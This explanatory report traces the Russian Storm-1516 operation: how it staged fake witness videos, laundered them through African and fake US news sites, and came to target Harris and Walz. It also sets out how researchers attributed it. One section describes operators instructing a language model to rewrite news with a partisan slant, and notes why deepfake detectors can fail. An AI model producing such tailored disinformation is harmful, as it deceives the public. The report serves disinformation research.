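# Darren Linvill's tracking of Storm-1516, the Russian fake-video campaign in the 2024 US election

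## What is Storm-1516, and how did Linvill and Warren find it?

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation that invents scandals and spreads them as news. It usually stages a video in which a real person, often a paid actor, plays a witness to something that never happened. Websites and social media influencers then repeat the story until its origin is hard to see. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, two professors at Clemson University in South Carolina, first described the operation in December 2023. The early stories attacked Ukraine and its president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In late August 2024, the operation began attacking Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates for US president and vice-president. Investigators have since connected it with the remains of a propaganda network built by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin and, less firmly, with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence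 agency.

Linvill is a professor of communication and Warren is an economist. In 2017 they began studying the Internet Research Agency (IRA) together, the Saint Petersburg "troll factory" that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. On 31 July 2018 they and the news site FiveThirtyEight published an archive of nearly three million tweets from these accounts, which reporters soon used, for example in BuzzFeed News' *Russian Trolls Swarmed The Charlottesville March* (2018). Linvill and Warren's *Troll Factories* (2018) sorted the accounts into five types: right troll, left troll, news feed, hashtag gamer and fearmonger. The partnership grew into the Media Forensics Hub, a Clemson research group on online deception, which opened in May 2020 and which they direct together. According to Media Forensics Hub's *The Hub at Clemson University*, a $3.8 million grant from the Knight Foundation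 in 2022, which Clemson is matching, allowed the group to hire four more faculty members.

For the IRA study, Linvill and Warren relied on two lists of accounts that Twitter had linked to the agency and given to Congress. In 2023 they had no such list, so they had to infer from the way the stories spread that one operation was behind them.

### Narrative laundering

Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, described what they had found as narrative laundering, which means hiding the origin of a false story by passing it through other outlets. Its three stages are named after those of money laundering. In placement, someone posts the false story for the first time. In layering, the story moves to sources that look more credible than the original post, and repetition makes it more believable. In integration, real users and trusted outlets take it up. Linvill and Warren took this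 model from two 2018 works, a master's thesis by S. M. Korta and a paper by K. Meleshevich and B. Schafer. An older version, from 2012, described stories drifting into the mainstream without anyone directing them. The newer model assumes that someone planned the laundering, so anyone who applies it has to show evidence of a plan as well as evidence that the story moved toward the mainstream.

Linvill and Warren cite a Soviet precedent. In 1983 the KGB planted a letter in *The Patriot*, an Indian newspaper it had created some years earlier to spread pro-Soviet propaganda. The letter, headlined "AIDS may Invade India", purported to come from a respected American scientist and claimed that the virus originated at Fort Detrick, a US biological warfare research facility in Maryland. The KGB could then cite the newspaper as a source in later efforts. Linvill and Warren point to a 2006 study in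 which as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS came from a US government laboratory, though such a survey can't show how much of that belief came from the letter. Forty years after the letter, a campaign only had to buy space in someone else's newspaper instead of creating its own.

### The Cartier story, day by day

Zelensky and his wife, Olena Zelenska, travelled to New York in September 2023 for the United Nations General Assembly. Rumours about her shopping had already been circulating for months. In December 2022, according to The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska’s $1.1m Cartier haul*, the American talk-show host Candace Owens posted a false claim that Zelenska had spent €40,000 in a Paris shop.

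On 30 September a YouTube account in the name of Marshall Leonard, created in 2020, uploaded its only video. According to Snopes, the video purported to be a screen recording of an Instagram clip, and the Instagram account was private by the time the story spread. In the clip, a woman with a West African accent said she had recently immigrated from Benin and found work as a sales intern at Cartier on Fifth Avenue. She said Zelenska had become angry with her service and insisted that Cartier fire her, and that she had taken a copy of the $1.1 million receipt on her way out. The receipt stays on screen long enough for viewers to capture it clearly and check it. Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, pointed out in its rebuttal, *Fake from Nigeria*, that the receipt is dated 22 September, when Zelenska was in Ottawa.

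NetAfrique, a French-language news page in Burkina Faso, ran the story on 2 October. Within hours, at least four more African sites had published versions of it, including English ones in Ghana and Nigeria. All of them linked to the video, and none offered any other evidence. The first English version appeared in *The Nation*, a Nigerian newspaper, which listed it among its sponsored content, meaning somebody had paid for it to appear. Readers who followed a social media link to the article would not have seen the label.

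Starting the next day, an X account called Woke Martin posted *The Nation*'s article close to a dozen times in replies to right-leaning influencers. The account had posted nothing before that week, and all 306 of its followers were empty accounts with default profiles.

One of the influencers it targeted, an account called Lord Bebo, posted a thread on the story on 4 October that drew nearly three quarters of a million views. Linvill and Warren suggested at the time that the spam had worked. The timing fits, but it does not prove that the replies caused the thread. Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Ukraine*, later wrote that they believed the person behind the account was part of a network around the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation from Prigozhin's old disinformation empire. If so, Lord Bebo may not have needed Woke Martin's prompting.

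More than three dozen Russian-language outlets carried the story on 4 and 5 October, including *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* and Ren TV on the first day and RT and Lenta.ru on the second. All of them gave the Nigerian newspaper as the original source. Linvill and Warren thought a single actor had probably arranged some or many of these articles, but that is a guess, since news sites copy one another without prompting. On 5 October the Russian embassy in London also posted a link to *The Nation*. *Newsweek* was already fact-checking the claim by then, but users shared it in English more than 20,000 times on X alone.

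The Italian news site Open identified the woman on 7 October. She was a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg, the IRA's home city. She did not live in New York and had never worked for Cartier. The Economist credits the identification to Open, the BBC and facial-recognition software. The identification is the best single piece of evidence in the case because it does not depend on interpreting posting patterns. It places the performer in Russia, though her address alone does not show who hired her.

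### From one story to twelve

Linvill and Warren found only one outlet with an apparent American readership that had carried the Cartier story, DC Weekly. It was a fake Washington news site with invented reporters and AI-rewritten articles, and its web records led to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer living in Russia. They classed its article as integration, but called it "constructed integration" because the seemingly credible American outlet was fake. This stretches the term, which otherwise means genuine sources picking up a story. Later, in a 2024 CNN story that ABC17 News carried, Linvill instead placed the fake news pages under layering and kept integration for social media, starting with real pro-Russian influencers. That version fits the Cartier dates better, since DC Weekly published the story on 3 October, a day before Lord Bebo and the Russian press.

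DC Weekly also led Linvill and Warren to the rest of the operation. Among the articles it featured between August and December 2023, they found eleven more with the same history. In each case, a newly active account posted a video of someone telling a story in the first person. One or more foreign sites, many of them African or Arabic, reported the video as news. DC Weekly then published its own version, and the story spread on social media.

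| DC Weekly date (2023) | Claim | Some of the other sites that ran it | English-language posts (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Prince Andrew abused children on a visit to Ukraine | News Ghana, The Intel Drop | 40,000 |
| 20 September | NATO servicemen assaulted a Turkish-German woman | On4 TV, The Intel Drop | 250 |
| 3 October | Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier | NetAfrique, The Nation | 20,000 |
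| 25 October | Ukraine planned to attack the German embassy in Kyiv and blame Russia | The Islander, The Intel Drop, The Nation | 160 |
| 30 October | Hamas thanked Ukraine for weapons | The Yemeni Scene, The Nation | 6,000 |
| 4 November | The murderer of two Swedish football fans had fought for Ukraine's Azov unit | Senenews, The Nation, The Intel Drop | 35 |
| 4 November | Zelenska's foundation trafficked children | NetAfrique, Senenews, The Intel Drop | 4,000 |
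| 24 November | Zelensky secretly owned two yachts worth $75 million | The Islander, Senenews | 40,000 |
| 29 November | The US Secret Service was preparing a refuge for Zelensky | The Intel Drop, MyNewsGH | 2,000 |
| 29 November | Ukraine agreed with Alexander Soros to bury toxic waste on its land | The Nation, Senenews, The Intel Drop | 200 |
| 1 December | An American charity harvested Ukrainian soldiers' organs | MyNewsGH, The Nation | 25 |
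| 8 December | A leaked call revealed what Zelensky thought of his allies | The Nation, iHarare | 850 |

The counts are conservative estimates for the month after each story first appeared. The stories about Prince Andrew, the yachts and Cartier make up nearly nine-tenths of the total.

Linvill and Warren argued that the twelve stories belonged together because they shared a theme, spread by the same route and all appeared on DC Weekly. Their appearance on DC Weekly adds little, because the search began there, but the overlap among the other sites is more persuasive. Eleven of the twelve ran in *The Nation*, a Nigerian newspaper, or The Intel Drop. The exception, the yacht story, ran in Senenews, a Senegalese site that carried three of the others. The Intel Drop might have published any anti-Western rumour it found, but it is harder to explain why *The Nation* kept running obscure allegations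 about Ukraine unless somebody was placing them there.

The pattern has exceptions. The leaked call was an audio recording with no witness in it, and the account that posted the Prince Andrew video had four other videos. DC Weekly published the Secret Service story a day before any other site on Linvill and Warren's list. The cases still belong together, but Linvill and Warren slightly overstate the similarity when they call the laundering process "identical" in many of them.

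In its 2016 campaign, the IRA put its effort into fake accounts with personalities and followings, which took part in American arguments for months or years. The 2023 operation put its effort into the video and the chain of outlets, and real users did most of the spreading. Its fake accounts were disposable. Woke Martin had no real followers to lose, and DC Weekly had no social media presence. *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* (Tuquero, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports Linvill's view that this method was new by the standards of recent elections but close to what Russia had done historically. He said the difference from KGB days was that "a handful of people" could now do the whole job in a couple of days.

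### A name and a new target

In December 2023 the Hub also worked with the BBC on the yacht story. The Hub lists the resulting article, *How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid*, among its press coverage. According to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025), the Republican politicians J. D. Vance and Marjorie Taylor Greene had repeated the claim in 2023. Facta's article summarises an investigation by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference.

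The operation's name came from Microsoft, whose Threat Analysis Center tracks state-backed influence campaigns and labels emerging groups with the word "Storm" and four digits. "Storm-1516" appears in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election*, dated 17 April 2024. The report's account closely matches Clemson's. In both, a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist appears on a purpose-built video channel, a network of seemingly unconnected sites picks up the story, and American users repeat it without knowing its source. Microsoft's analysts did not set out their evidence, so it is hard to say how far their account independently confirms Clemson's. They still described the operation's output as anti-Ukraine.

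That changed over the summer. In July, after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, the operation circulated a fake recording in which Barack Obama appeared to blame the Democrats for the attack, as Facta recounts. When President Biden then left the race, Russian operations at first struggled to adjust, according to Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024). From late August, Storm-1516 targeted Harris and Walz. One video showed supposed Harris supporters attacking a supposed Trump rally-goer. In another, an actor claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run in 2011. A days-old website posing as a San Francisco news outlet carried the story. By 3 October 2024, the Hub had counted at least 52 stories since August 2023.

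Linvill thought this served the same purpose as before. Russia cared about the election, he told Tuquero, because of "the existential threat they face in Ukraine", and Trump had promised to end the war there within 24 hours. Events after the vote support Linvill's view. On 7 November, a pro-Russian account on X posted a video of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin in a Trump T-shirt, with a call to cut off Ukraine's funding. Linvill and Warren believe that Storm-1516 made the video, which they found on a Russian-language Discord channel nearly two weeks before election day. If they are right, the operation had its next Ukraine story ready while the campaign was still running.

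Support for Ukraine explains only part of what the operation produced. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, told Tuquero that the Russians also wanted to undermine American institutions and the country's reputation abroad. Linvill said that their work in the final days before the election aimed to cast doubt on the result in case Trump lost. In February 2024, the month the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in prison, Storm-1516 spread a false story that his wife was having affairs, which had no obvious connection to Western aid to Kyiv.

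## How did they trace the videos, including the claims about Tim Walz, to Russia?

Calling one of these videos Russian means judging both that it belongs to Storm-1516 and that Russians run Storm-1516. Researchers can link a video to the operation by comparing the account that posted it, the performer and the websites that first carried it with those in earlier cases. Such comparisons can't identify the people in charge, so investigators also need server records, payments or messages. Linvill and Warren made many of the comparisons, while most of the evidence about who pays and who gives orders came from governments, journalists and a hack.

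### The claims about Walz, in order

Before he entered politics, Walz taught social studies and coached football at Mankato West High School in Minnesota. In October 2024, several people accused him of sexually abusing students. None of them produced credible evidence, and the accusations did not all come from the same source.

On 5 October Dougan appeared on RedPill78, an online show that promotes the QAnon conspiracy theory, with an anonymous man called "Rick". Rick said that he had been an exchange student at the school in 2004 and that Walz had assaulted him, according to Wired's *Russian Propaganda Unit Appears to Be Behind Spread of False Tim Walz...* (2024). The US State Department had no record of his exchange programme placing anyone from Kazakhstan, his supposed home country, in the area's schools between 2000 and 2020. Dougan offered CBS News documents as proof (*Russian disinformation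 groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say*). The date of birth on the visa did not match the age Rick had given, and the programme certificate had the wrong logo.

A week later an X user called Matt Wallace suggested, again without evidence, that Walz had behaved improperly on student trips to China. On 13 October an anonymous X account called Black Insurrectionist posted a clip of Dougan's interview and screenshots of emails in which a supposed victim described an incident at a concert in 1995. Other users soon noticed a text cursor in one of the screenshots, which suggested that someone had been editing the document. Within days another conspiracy theorist posted a video in which he claimed, without offering proof, to have spoken to a victim by phone.

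On 16 October, an X account in the name of Matt Metro posted a four-minute video. A man with an accent introduced himself as Matthew Metro, a former student, and said Walz had groped and kissed him in a classroom in 1997. A Matthew Metro had attended the school, but he told The Washington Post that he was not the man in the video and that nothing of the kind had happened. The impostor also mispronounced the names of the city and the school, according to AFP's *Tim Walz targeted by unfounded sexual abuse claim* (2024). Three days after the video appeared, more than 100 of Dougan's websites published a story at once that combined the Rick interview, the Black Insurrectionist posts and the Metro video.

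### Why Linvill pointed to Storm-1516

"There is little doubt this is Storm-1516," Linvill told Wired about the Metro video. He said the operation usually created an X or YouTube account to place a story, and this account fitted that pattern. It dated from October 2023 and had done little except repost photos of dogs until October 2024, when it began sharing accusations against Walz. Linvill also recognised the format, in which a supposed victim tells his own story, and the subject, because he considered sexual deviance a favourite theme of the operation. He told AFP that other Storm-1516 fakes had used performers who appeared to be of West African heritage, although researchers had identified only one of them. The first website to carry the video was patriotvoicenews.com, which resembled sites that Dougan had created.

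Some of these signs are weak. Any hoaxer can find a dormant account and someone to read a script, and sexual smears are common in politics. The operation doesn't always use such accounts either. In a 2025 report published by SGDSN, the French government's defence and security secretariat, Viginum examined 77 operations that it attributes to Storm-1516 and found disposable accounts in 45 of them.

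The website is much better evidence. Someone registered it in early August and updated the registration on 14 October, two days before the video appeared. Linvill judged the site by its resemblance to others, but Viginum later assigned it to Dougan's network, which the agency had mapped by comparing how sites were registered, configured and used. An imitator could have copied the video's style, but would have needed Dougan's help, or some luck, for it to appear first on one of his sites. However, other Russian groups also publish on that network, including the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), so the website is stronger evidence that the video came from people who work with Dougan than that it came from Storm-1516 in particular. Viginum did attribute the video to Storm-1516, and lists it as the 55th of the 77 operations.

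Linvill was more cautious about the accusations as a group. He told CBS News that at least two of the four claims it had examined (not counting the alleged phone call) seemed to be directly linked to Storm-1516. He presumably meant the Rick interview and the Metro video, the two he discussed. He linked the interview to Storm-1516 through Dougan, whose presence he called "basically a neon sign saying that maybe it's connected to Russia". He also said he thought Russia wanted people to know it was behind the stories. That is hard to reconcile with narrative laundering, which is meant to hide a story's origin. Dougan may simply have wanted the publicity. His appearance shows that he promoted Rick's story, but it doesn't show who invented it or who found Rick.

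### The Black Insurrectionist account

Researchers had not linked Black Insurrectionist to Russian disinformation when CBS News published its article. A few days later, on 25 October, an Associated Press investigation, *The 'Black Insurrectionist' was actually white. The deception did not stop there* (Slodysko, 2024), tied the account to Jason G. Palmer, a white man from upstate New York. A video on the account showed Palmer's email address in the corner of a computer screen. A screenshot the account posted in January 2024 contained a username that matched a Skype account linked to the same address.

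Palmer gave contradictory answers. He said he had been involved with the account but had not created it, that he had once owned it and sold it that spring, and that a Black friend mainly ran it. He also said he had helped make the claims about Walz with "big people. National people", whom he would not name. Others may therefore have been involved, but Slodysko found nothing that connects the account to Russia.

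Some news coverage attributed more to Storm-1516 than the researchers had, and Linvill's "at least two" was a better description. The New Republic, citing Wired, reported that experts believed the operation was behind DocNetyoutube, another anonymous X account, whose owner claimed to have spoken with a former student abused by Walz. The experts in Wired's article had attributed the Metro video and a wider campaign against Walz to the operation, but not that account. Black Insurrectionist helped Dougan by spreading his interview, but Americans can repeat a Russian story without working for Russia. Black Insurrectionist also made a similar accusation against Walz in the same week, so anyone judging by subject alone would probably have wrongly attributed it to Storm-1516.

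### What US intelligence officials disclosed

On 22 October an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, briefed reporters anonymously. The agencies had concluded that Russian influence actors "created and amplified" content accusing Walz of misconduct, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. intel officials say Russia is behind attempts to smear Tim Walz* (2024). The official said the video showed "several indicators of manipulation" and matched a Russian tactic of making "staged direct-to-camera videos".

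The briefing supported Linvill's view that the video was Russian. But in the remarks that Michigan Public reported, the official did not name Storm-1516 or the Russian organisation responsible, describe the indicators, or say which of the separate accusations were Russian. The reasons given in public, like Linvill's, were mostly about resemblance to earlier videos. The agencies may also have had intercepted messages or informants, so it is difficult for outsiders to know how much the assessment adds to the public evidence.

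### From DC Weekly to Dougan

The first firm lead to a person came from DC Weekly, the fake Washington news site. In 2023 Linvill and Warren connected it with Dougan through a shared IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), a domain record (which shows who registered a site's name or how it was set up) and a security certificate (which lets browsers check that they have reached the right site). Unrelated websites often share an IP address, so that link would be weak by itself, but all three together are harder to explain as coincidence.

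Viginum reached the same conclusion from its own study of the network. DC Weekly shared a small group of servers with personal sites that Dougan openly claimed, including one he registered in April 2017 to sell computer equipment. By 25 March 2025, Viginum had linked at least 293 current and former sites to the network. It considers Dougan responsible for registering and maintaining them, and thinks he may also help create the stories.

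However, Dougan didn't necessarily write the sites he hosted. He also hosted websites for pro-Russian American influencers, and after he fell out with one of them, Mike Jones, he said that some of the network's sites were Jones's. The records are good evidence that Dougan ran the network's infrastructure, but they don't show who paid him or who chose the targets.

### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

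*Writers of the Storm* (Warren, Linvill and colleagues, 2024) came out of the Hub's investigation course for students and appeared less than two weeks before the election. It concluded that Storm-1516 was "tightly connected" to the R-FBI, which Prigozhin had set up in 2021, supposedly to document human rights abuses in the West. Warren and colleagues thought the two behaved too similarly for coincidence or shared aims to explain it.

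According to Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024), the report found that the online networks spreading stories from Storm-1516 and the R-FBI overlapped heavily, and that the two groups used similar tactics, such as inventing local news outlets. Both had also used West African diaspora actors to play Black Americans. Warren and colleagues believed that the two were "part of a common structure". In their account, the R-FBI and the related BRICS Journalist Association maintained a distribution network that carried their own material as well as Storm-1516's.

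The overlap in distribution is good evidence that the R-FBI helped to spread the stories, but weaker evidence of who made them. The actors are more direct evidence of that, although two groups could hire similar actors through the same intermediary. Defense One went further than the Hub by describing the 52 stories the Hub had counted for Storm-1516 as the R-FBI's own.

Viginum later found evidence that Storm-1516 planned with Project Lakhta, the wider Prigozhin operation that included the IRA. On 20 October 2023, someone whom Viginum links to Lakhta with high confidence registered a fake French recruitment site for Ukraine's Azov unit. Ten days later, Storm-1516 released false testimony from an Algerian man who said he had joined Azov, which drew attention to the site. The same thing happened in December with a fake Ukrainian site promoting transgender causes, which Storm-1516 publicised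 five days after its registration. Lakhta accounts helped spread both stories. Viginum argues that the two groups must have coordinated, and the short intervals make that convincing.

At least 17 outlets that carried Storm-1516's stories had previously carried Lakhta's, including NetAfrique, the Burkinabe page that ran the Cartier story. Microsoft suggested in 2024 that Storm-1516 was an offshoot of the IRA, perhaps run by IRA veterans in Saint Petersburg, but Viginum could not confirm all of this.

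### The money and the GRU

Other evidence points to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. In October 2024 The Washington Post reported on documents it had obtained from a European intelligence service. According to Viginum's summary of the documents, a GRU officer named Yuri Khoroshenky, who also used the name Khoroshevsky, had paid Dougan since April 2022. He regularly met Dougan and Valery Korovin, the director of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank founded by the ultranationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin. The documents placed Khoroshenky in Unit 29155, a part of the GRU that investigators have linked to sabotage and attempted assassinations.

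On 31 December 2024 the US government imposed sanctions on the CGE and Korovin. In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere...*, the US Treasury accused a GRU officer of directing them to run influence operations against the election. The Treasury said the GRU had helped pay for a server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and a network of at least 100 fake news sites. It also said the CGE had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate.

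The Metro video fits that description well, but the Treasury did not name Walz, Dougan or Storm-1516. GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* noted that officials had not said which party's candidate they meant. The announcement also mentioned "U.S.-based facilitators", which does not describe Dougan, who was living in Moscow. Like the intelligence briefing in October, the announcement gave the government's conclusions without the underlying evidence.

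Viginum could not confirm that Khoroshenky or Unit 29155 took a direct part in Storm-1516. It found an October 2022 conference programme that listed Khoroshevsky as the CGE's deputy director, at an event that Dougan and Korovin also attended. Leaked personal data listed a Yuri Khoroshenky with the same patronymic at the address of the GRU's headquarters, which journalists have used to identify other GRU officers. This is useful circumstantial evidence of the man's identity, but it doesn't show what he ordered.

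More direct evidence of the funding came in November 2026, when hackers published data from Dougan's devices. The German outlet Correctiv and the Russian outlet The Insider examined the data. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that they confirm the CGE financed Dougan's work. The data include his messages with Khoroshevsky, who regularly sent him proof of payments for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023.

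The hacked files could contain forgeries, but they match what The Washington Post had reported two years earlier from a different source. They leave little doubt that Dougan had Russian backing. The link to the GRU is less direct, because Hock relies on earlier media reports to identify Khoroshevsky as a member of Unit 29155. The payments were made at least nine months before the attacks on Walz, and some were made before Storm-1516 began, so they show who was funding the websites before the campaign against Walz but not who commissioned the Metro video.

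A separate leak of chats from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that runs influence campaigns, may also link Storm-1516 to the Kremlin. According to Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination with the Presidential Administration*, a representative of President Putin's administration shared progress reports on two campaigns, one against Zelensky and one against Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Gnida Project had already attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516 and believes that the operation's staff wrote the reports. Its conclusion therefore depends on those earlier attributions being correct.

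### Does the R-FBI evidence conflict with the GRU evidence?

The two sets of evidence mostly concern different parts of the campaign. The R-FBI and its associates spread the stories, Dougan ran websites that published them, and the CGE paid for the websites, reportedly with GRU money. Some people and outlets connect the two sides. The R-FBI publishes some of its "investigations" on Dougan's sites, and Viginum identified a Brazilian activist, Lucas Leiroz, who sat on the board of the BRICS Journalist Association and had worked with a news agency linked to another GRU unit.

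Viginum suggests that Storm-1516 drew on Prigozhin's resources after his death, when his media empire was being reorganised. But the first operation on Viginum's list, a story about a villa in Egypt, appeared on 20 August 2023, three days before he died. The reorganisation may have begun earlier, after his failed mutiny that June. Khoroshenky's reported payments to Dougan started more than a year before the mutiny, so the GRU did not simply inherit Dougan from Prigozhin.

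The evidence so far does not conflict, because it does not show two different organisations in overall command. Viginum is uncertain exactly how the work is divided, including who writes the stories, who makes the videos and who coordinates their release. IRA veterans could be producing videos on GRU orders, or choosing their own stories and using a network that the GRU helps to fund.

### Could the signs mislead?

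The main objection to Linvill's method is that a familiar style can mislead investigators, and other people can imitate it. He and Warren described the operation's methods publicly in December 2023, so by October 2024 anyone could have copied them. The method also risks being circular, because investigators who look for dormant accounts and supposed whistleblowers will keep finding cases that have them, and may miss Storm-1516 stories that don't. Lakhta had already used paid amateur actors and African news sites, so these features may be better evidence of a family of Russian operations than of a single group.

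Some evidence is harder to imitate. Viginum found that three YouTube accounts the operation used for three different stories in September 2023 were all created on 30 September 2022. The operators probably bought them from one supplier. That supplier could have had other customers, but an imitator who had only read about the operation would not have known to buy accounts of the same age.

Technical evidence of this kind became harder to find. From January 2024, the people running Dougan's network used Cloudflare more, a service that can conceal where a site is hosted. They also varied the sites' designs and stopped making mistakes that researchers had publicly described. By the time of the Walz videos, outside researchers had to rely more on style and on the order in which accounts and websites posted a story.

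Critics had questioned the Hub's judgement before. Racket News, a publication critical of disinformation research, published *FOIA Files* (Rushmore, 2024), which describes internal Twitter messages from May 2020. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, objected that the Hub kept attributing certain accounts to Russian trolls, and later that month questioned its heavy focus on Russia. The Hub does not seem to have replied publicly.

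Roth's objections concerned other accounts, three years before Storm-1516 appeared, so they are not evidence against the attribution of the Walz videos. They are still relevant to the Clemson researchers' method, because Twitter could see private user data that the researchers could not. Its successor, X, could presumably have checked who had logged in to the Matt Metro account, but it had not responded to CBS News when the article came out.

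## How much of the campaign was made with AI?

Until the 2024 election, Storm-1516 relied on AI much more for its articles than for its videos. From September 2023, a language model rewrote most of what DC Weekly published. Most of the witnesses in the videos seem to have been real people, although experts disagree about the man who posed as Matthew Metro and accused Walz of abuse. By 2026, the operation was also generating witnesses with AI.

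### The Metro video

Wired reported that detection tools indicated the use of AI in the Metro video. For *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Williams (2024) put the question to two experts, who gave opposite answers.

Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University in Wellington, thought the video was probably a deepfake. He said the top and bottom rows of teeth often merged just before the lips closed, and the eyebrows rose at moments that did not match the speech. The picture also jumped in or out between sentences. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the video through models trained to distinguish real voices, faces and mouth movements from generated ones. He found minor signs of AI in the audio, none in the face, and no evidence that anyone had altered the lips to fit new words. He thought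 the video was more likely a "cheapfake", in which someone impersonated Metro.

Farid's case is stronger. Heavy compression can blur teeth, and an actor who needs several takes will leave jumps between sentences, as Lensen acknowledged. The man in the video also looked nothing like the real Metro. Anyone using AI to imitate Metro would presumably have copied his face, though AI could also have disguised an actor or invented a face. But Lensen pointed out that the low resolution made it hard to be sure, and that deepfake makers often reduce the quality on purpose. The low quality also weakens Farid's negative findings, because it may have erased the traces he was looking for.

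Detection tools can't settle such a dispute by themselves. A detector is trained on real and generated footage, and its score reflects how closely a new clip resembles the generated examples. Repeated uploading can remove the traces that generation leaves or create similar ones, and a new video generator may leave traces that weren't in the training footage. Tools can also give different results because they check different things. If someone had filmed a real actor and altered only his voice, a tool that checks audio might flag the video while one that checks faces might not. No detector can show who made a video or whether its story is true. In this case, Metro's denial was enough to show that the video was false.

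*Incident 824*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, includes an editor's note that describes the video as an impersonation made without AI. The note cites only unspecified "further analysis", and the entry still lists deepfake technology and synthetic audio among the systems allegedly involved, so it adds little to Farid's assessment. An actor is still the more likely explanation, perhaps with some alteration of the sound.

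### Actors and imitated voices

Using an actor would also fit the operation's earlier practice. In most of the videos behind the first twelve stories, Linvill and Warren saw performers who appeared to be of African or Arab descent. They thought this casting made the stories more credible to African and Arab audiences, whose news sites often ran them first, and made a Russian origin less obvious. They seem to have judged the videos by watching them, without forensic tests. The strongest evidence that the operation used real people is the Cartier "intern", because reporters found the woman in Saint Petersburg.

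Two of the operation's fakes, the "leaked call" between Zelensky and his wife in December 2023 and the Obama recording in July 2024, had to imitate a famous person's voice. That takes a good mimic or voice-cloning software, whereas an unknown performer can play an unknown witness. These recordings are therefore more likely than the Metro video to have been made with AI. But Linvill and Warren did not say how the Zelensky call was made, and the need for a convincing imitation does not show whether the operation used a mimic or software.

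### DC Weekly's invented newsroom

The evidence of AI is much clearer in the operation's writing. DC Weekly listed seventeen journalists with impressive biographies, and none of them appears to have existed. The site used a photograph of Judy Batalion, a bestselling author, for both "Jessica Devlin", the senior political correspondent credited with the Cartier article, and another reporter, "Mandy Lewis". For "Tina Morris", supposedly a tenacious crime reporter, it used a picture of a German IT professional who appeared to be a man.

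Stealing photographs doesn't require AI, but the site's "About Us" page was probably written with it. The detector GPTZero rated all 17 sentences as machine-written, with more than 90% confidence in each. Two other profiles used photographs of real pro-Russian journalists, Sonja van den Ende and George Eliason, and linked to their own contact details. Linvill and Warren suggest the two may have appeared under their own names on an earlier version of the site.

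Before September 2023, DC Weekly mostly copied articles from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. This produced phrases such as "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft", although Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September it began publishing a different kind of article, which averaged about 200 words and had a neat introduction and a closing summary. Most of these articles used the same pictures as a Fox News story published the same day and told a very similar story in different words.

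Linvill and Warren estimated that fewer than 1% of these articles contained remarks the model had left about its instructions. A report on an execution in Florida ended with a note that it did not mention Fox News, "as per the given instructions". Another note, from the first day, listed OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author. Language models often misidentify themselves, so that note is good evidence that a model wrote the article but weaker evidence of which one.

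Other notes showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards American support for Ukraine, favourable treatment of Republicans and Donald Trump, and unfavourable treatment of Democrats, Joe Biden, large corporations and drug companies. They apparently applied these instructions whatever the subject, because dozens of articles about the war between Israel and Hamas also criticised drug companies. On the first day, a routine weather report about Hurricane Lee became an attack on broadcasters for "Profiting off Fear and Misery". At least once, the model added a note saying that it had written a neutral article despite instructions to be biased.

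Three articles ended with a "Score Explanation" that gave the story a score of 75. In one, the reason given was that alleged abuses at the US tax agency could affect public trust in government. Linvill and Warren concluded that the operators were using AI to choose which Fox News stories to rewrite, perhaps because the first day's results had been so odd. The notes support this, but they do not show what score a story needed or whether a person made the final choice.

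### What AI changed at DC Weekly

Researchers could compare the same propaganda site before and after the sudden switch to AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which Linvill and Warren co-wrote, analysed the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published from April to November 2023, using 20 September as the dividing line. Almost all of the copying before that date was word for word, though Linvill and Warren had already found an article from May that looked like an AI translation from Dutch.

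After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the gain. Wack and colleagues also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump at the time of the switch, and found a significant increase. That method gives the most weight to the weeks nearest the switch, when the site was unusually quiet, so the 2.4 figure is the safer estimate. The increase may not be due to AI alone, because the researchers could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time.

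Wack and colleagues also tested whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. A statistical model sorted the vocabulary of each period into 28 topics and estimated what share of each article belonged to each topic. They used these shares to calculate each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if an article belongs wholly to one topic, and about 3.3 (using natural logarithms) if all 28 topics have equal shares. A second model scored how strongly articles from June, before the site used AI, and October, after it started, matched four descriptions.

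| Average score | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy per article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

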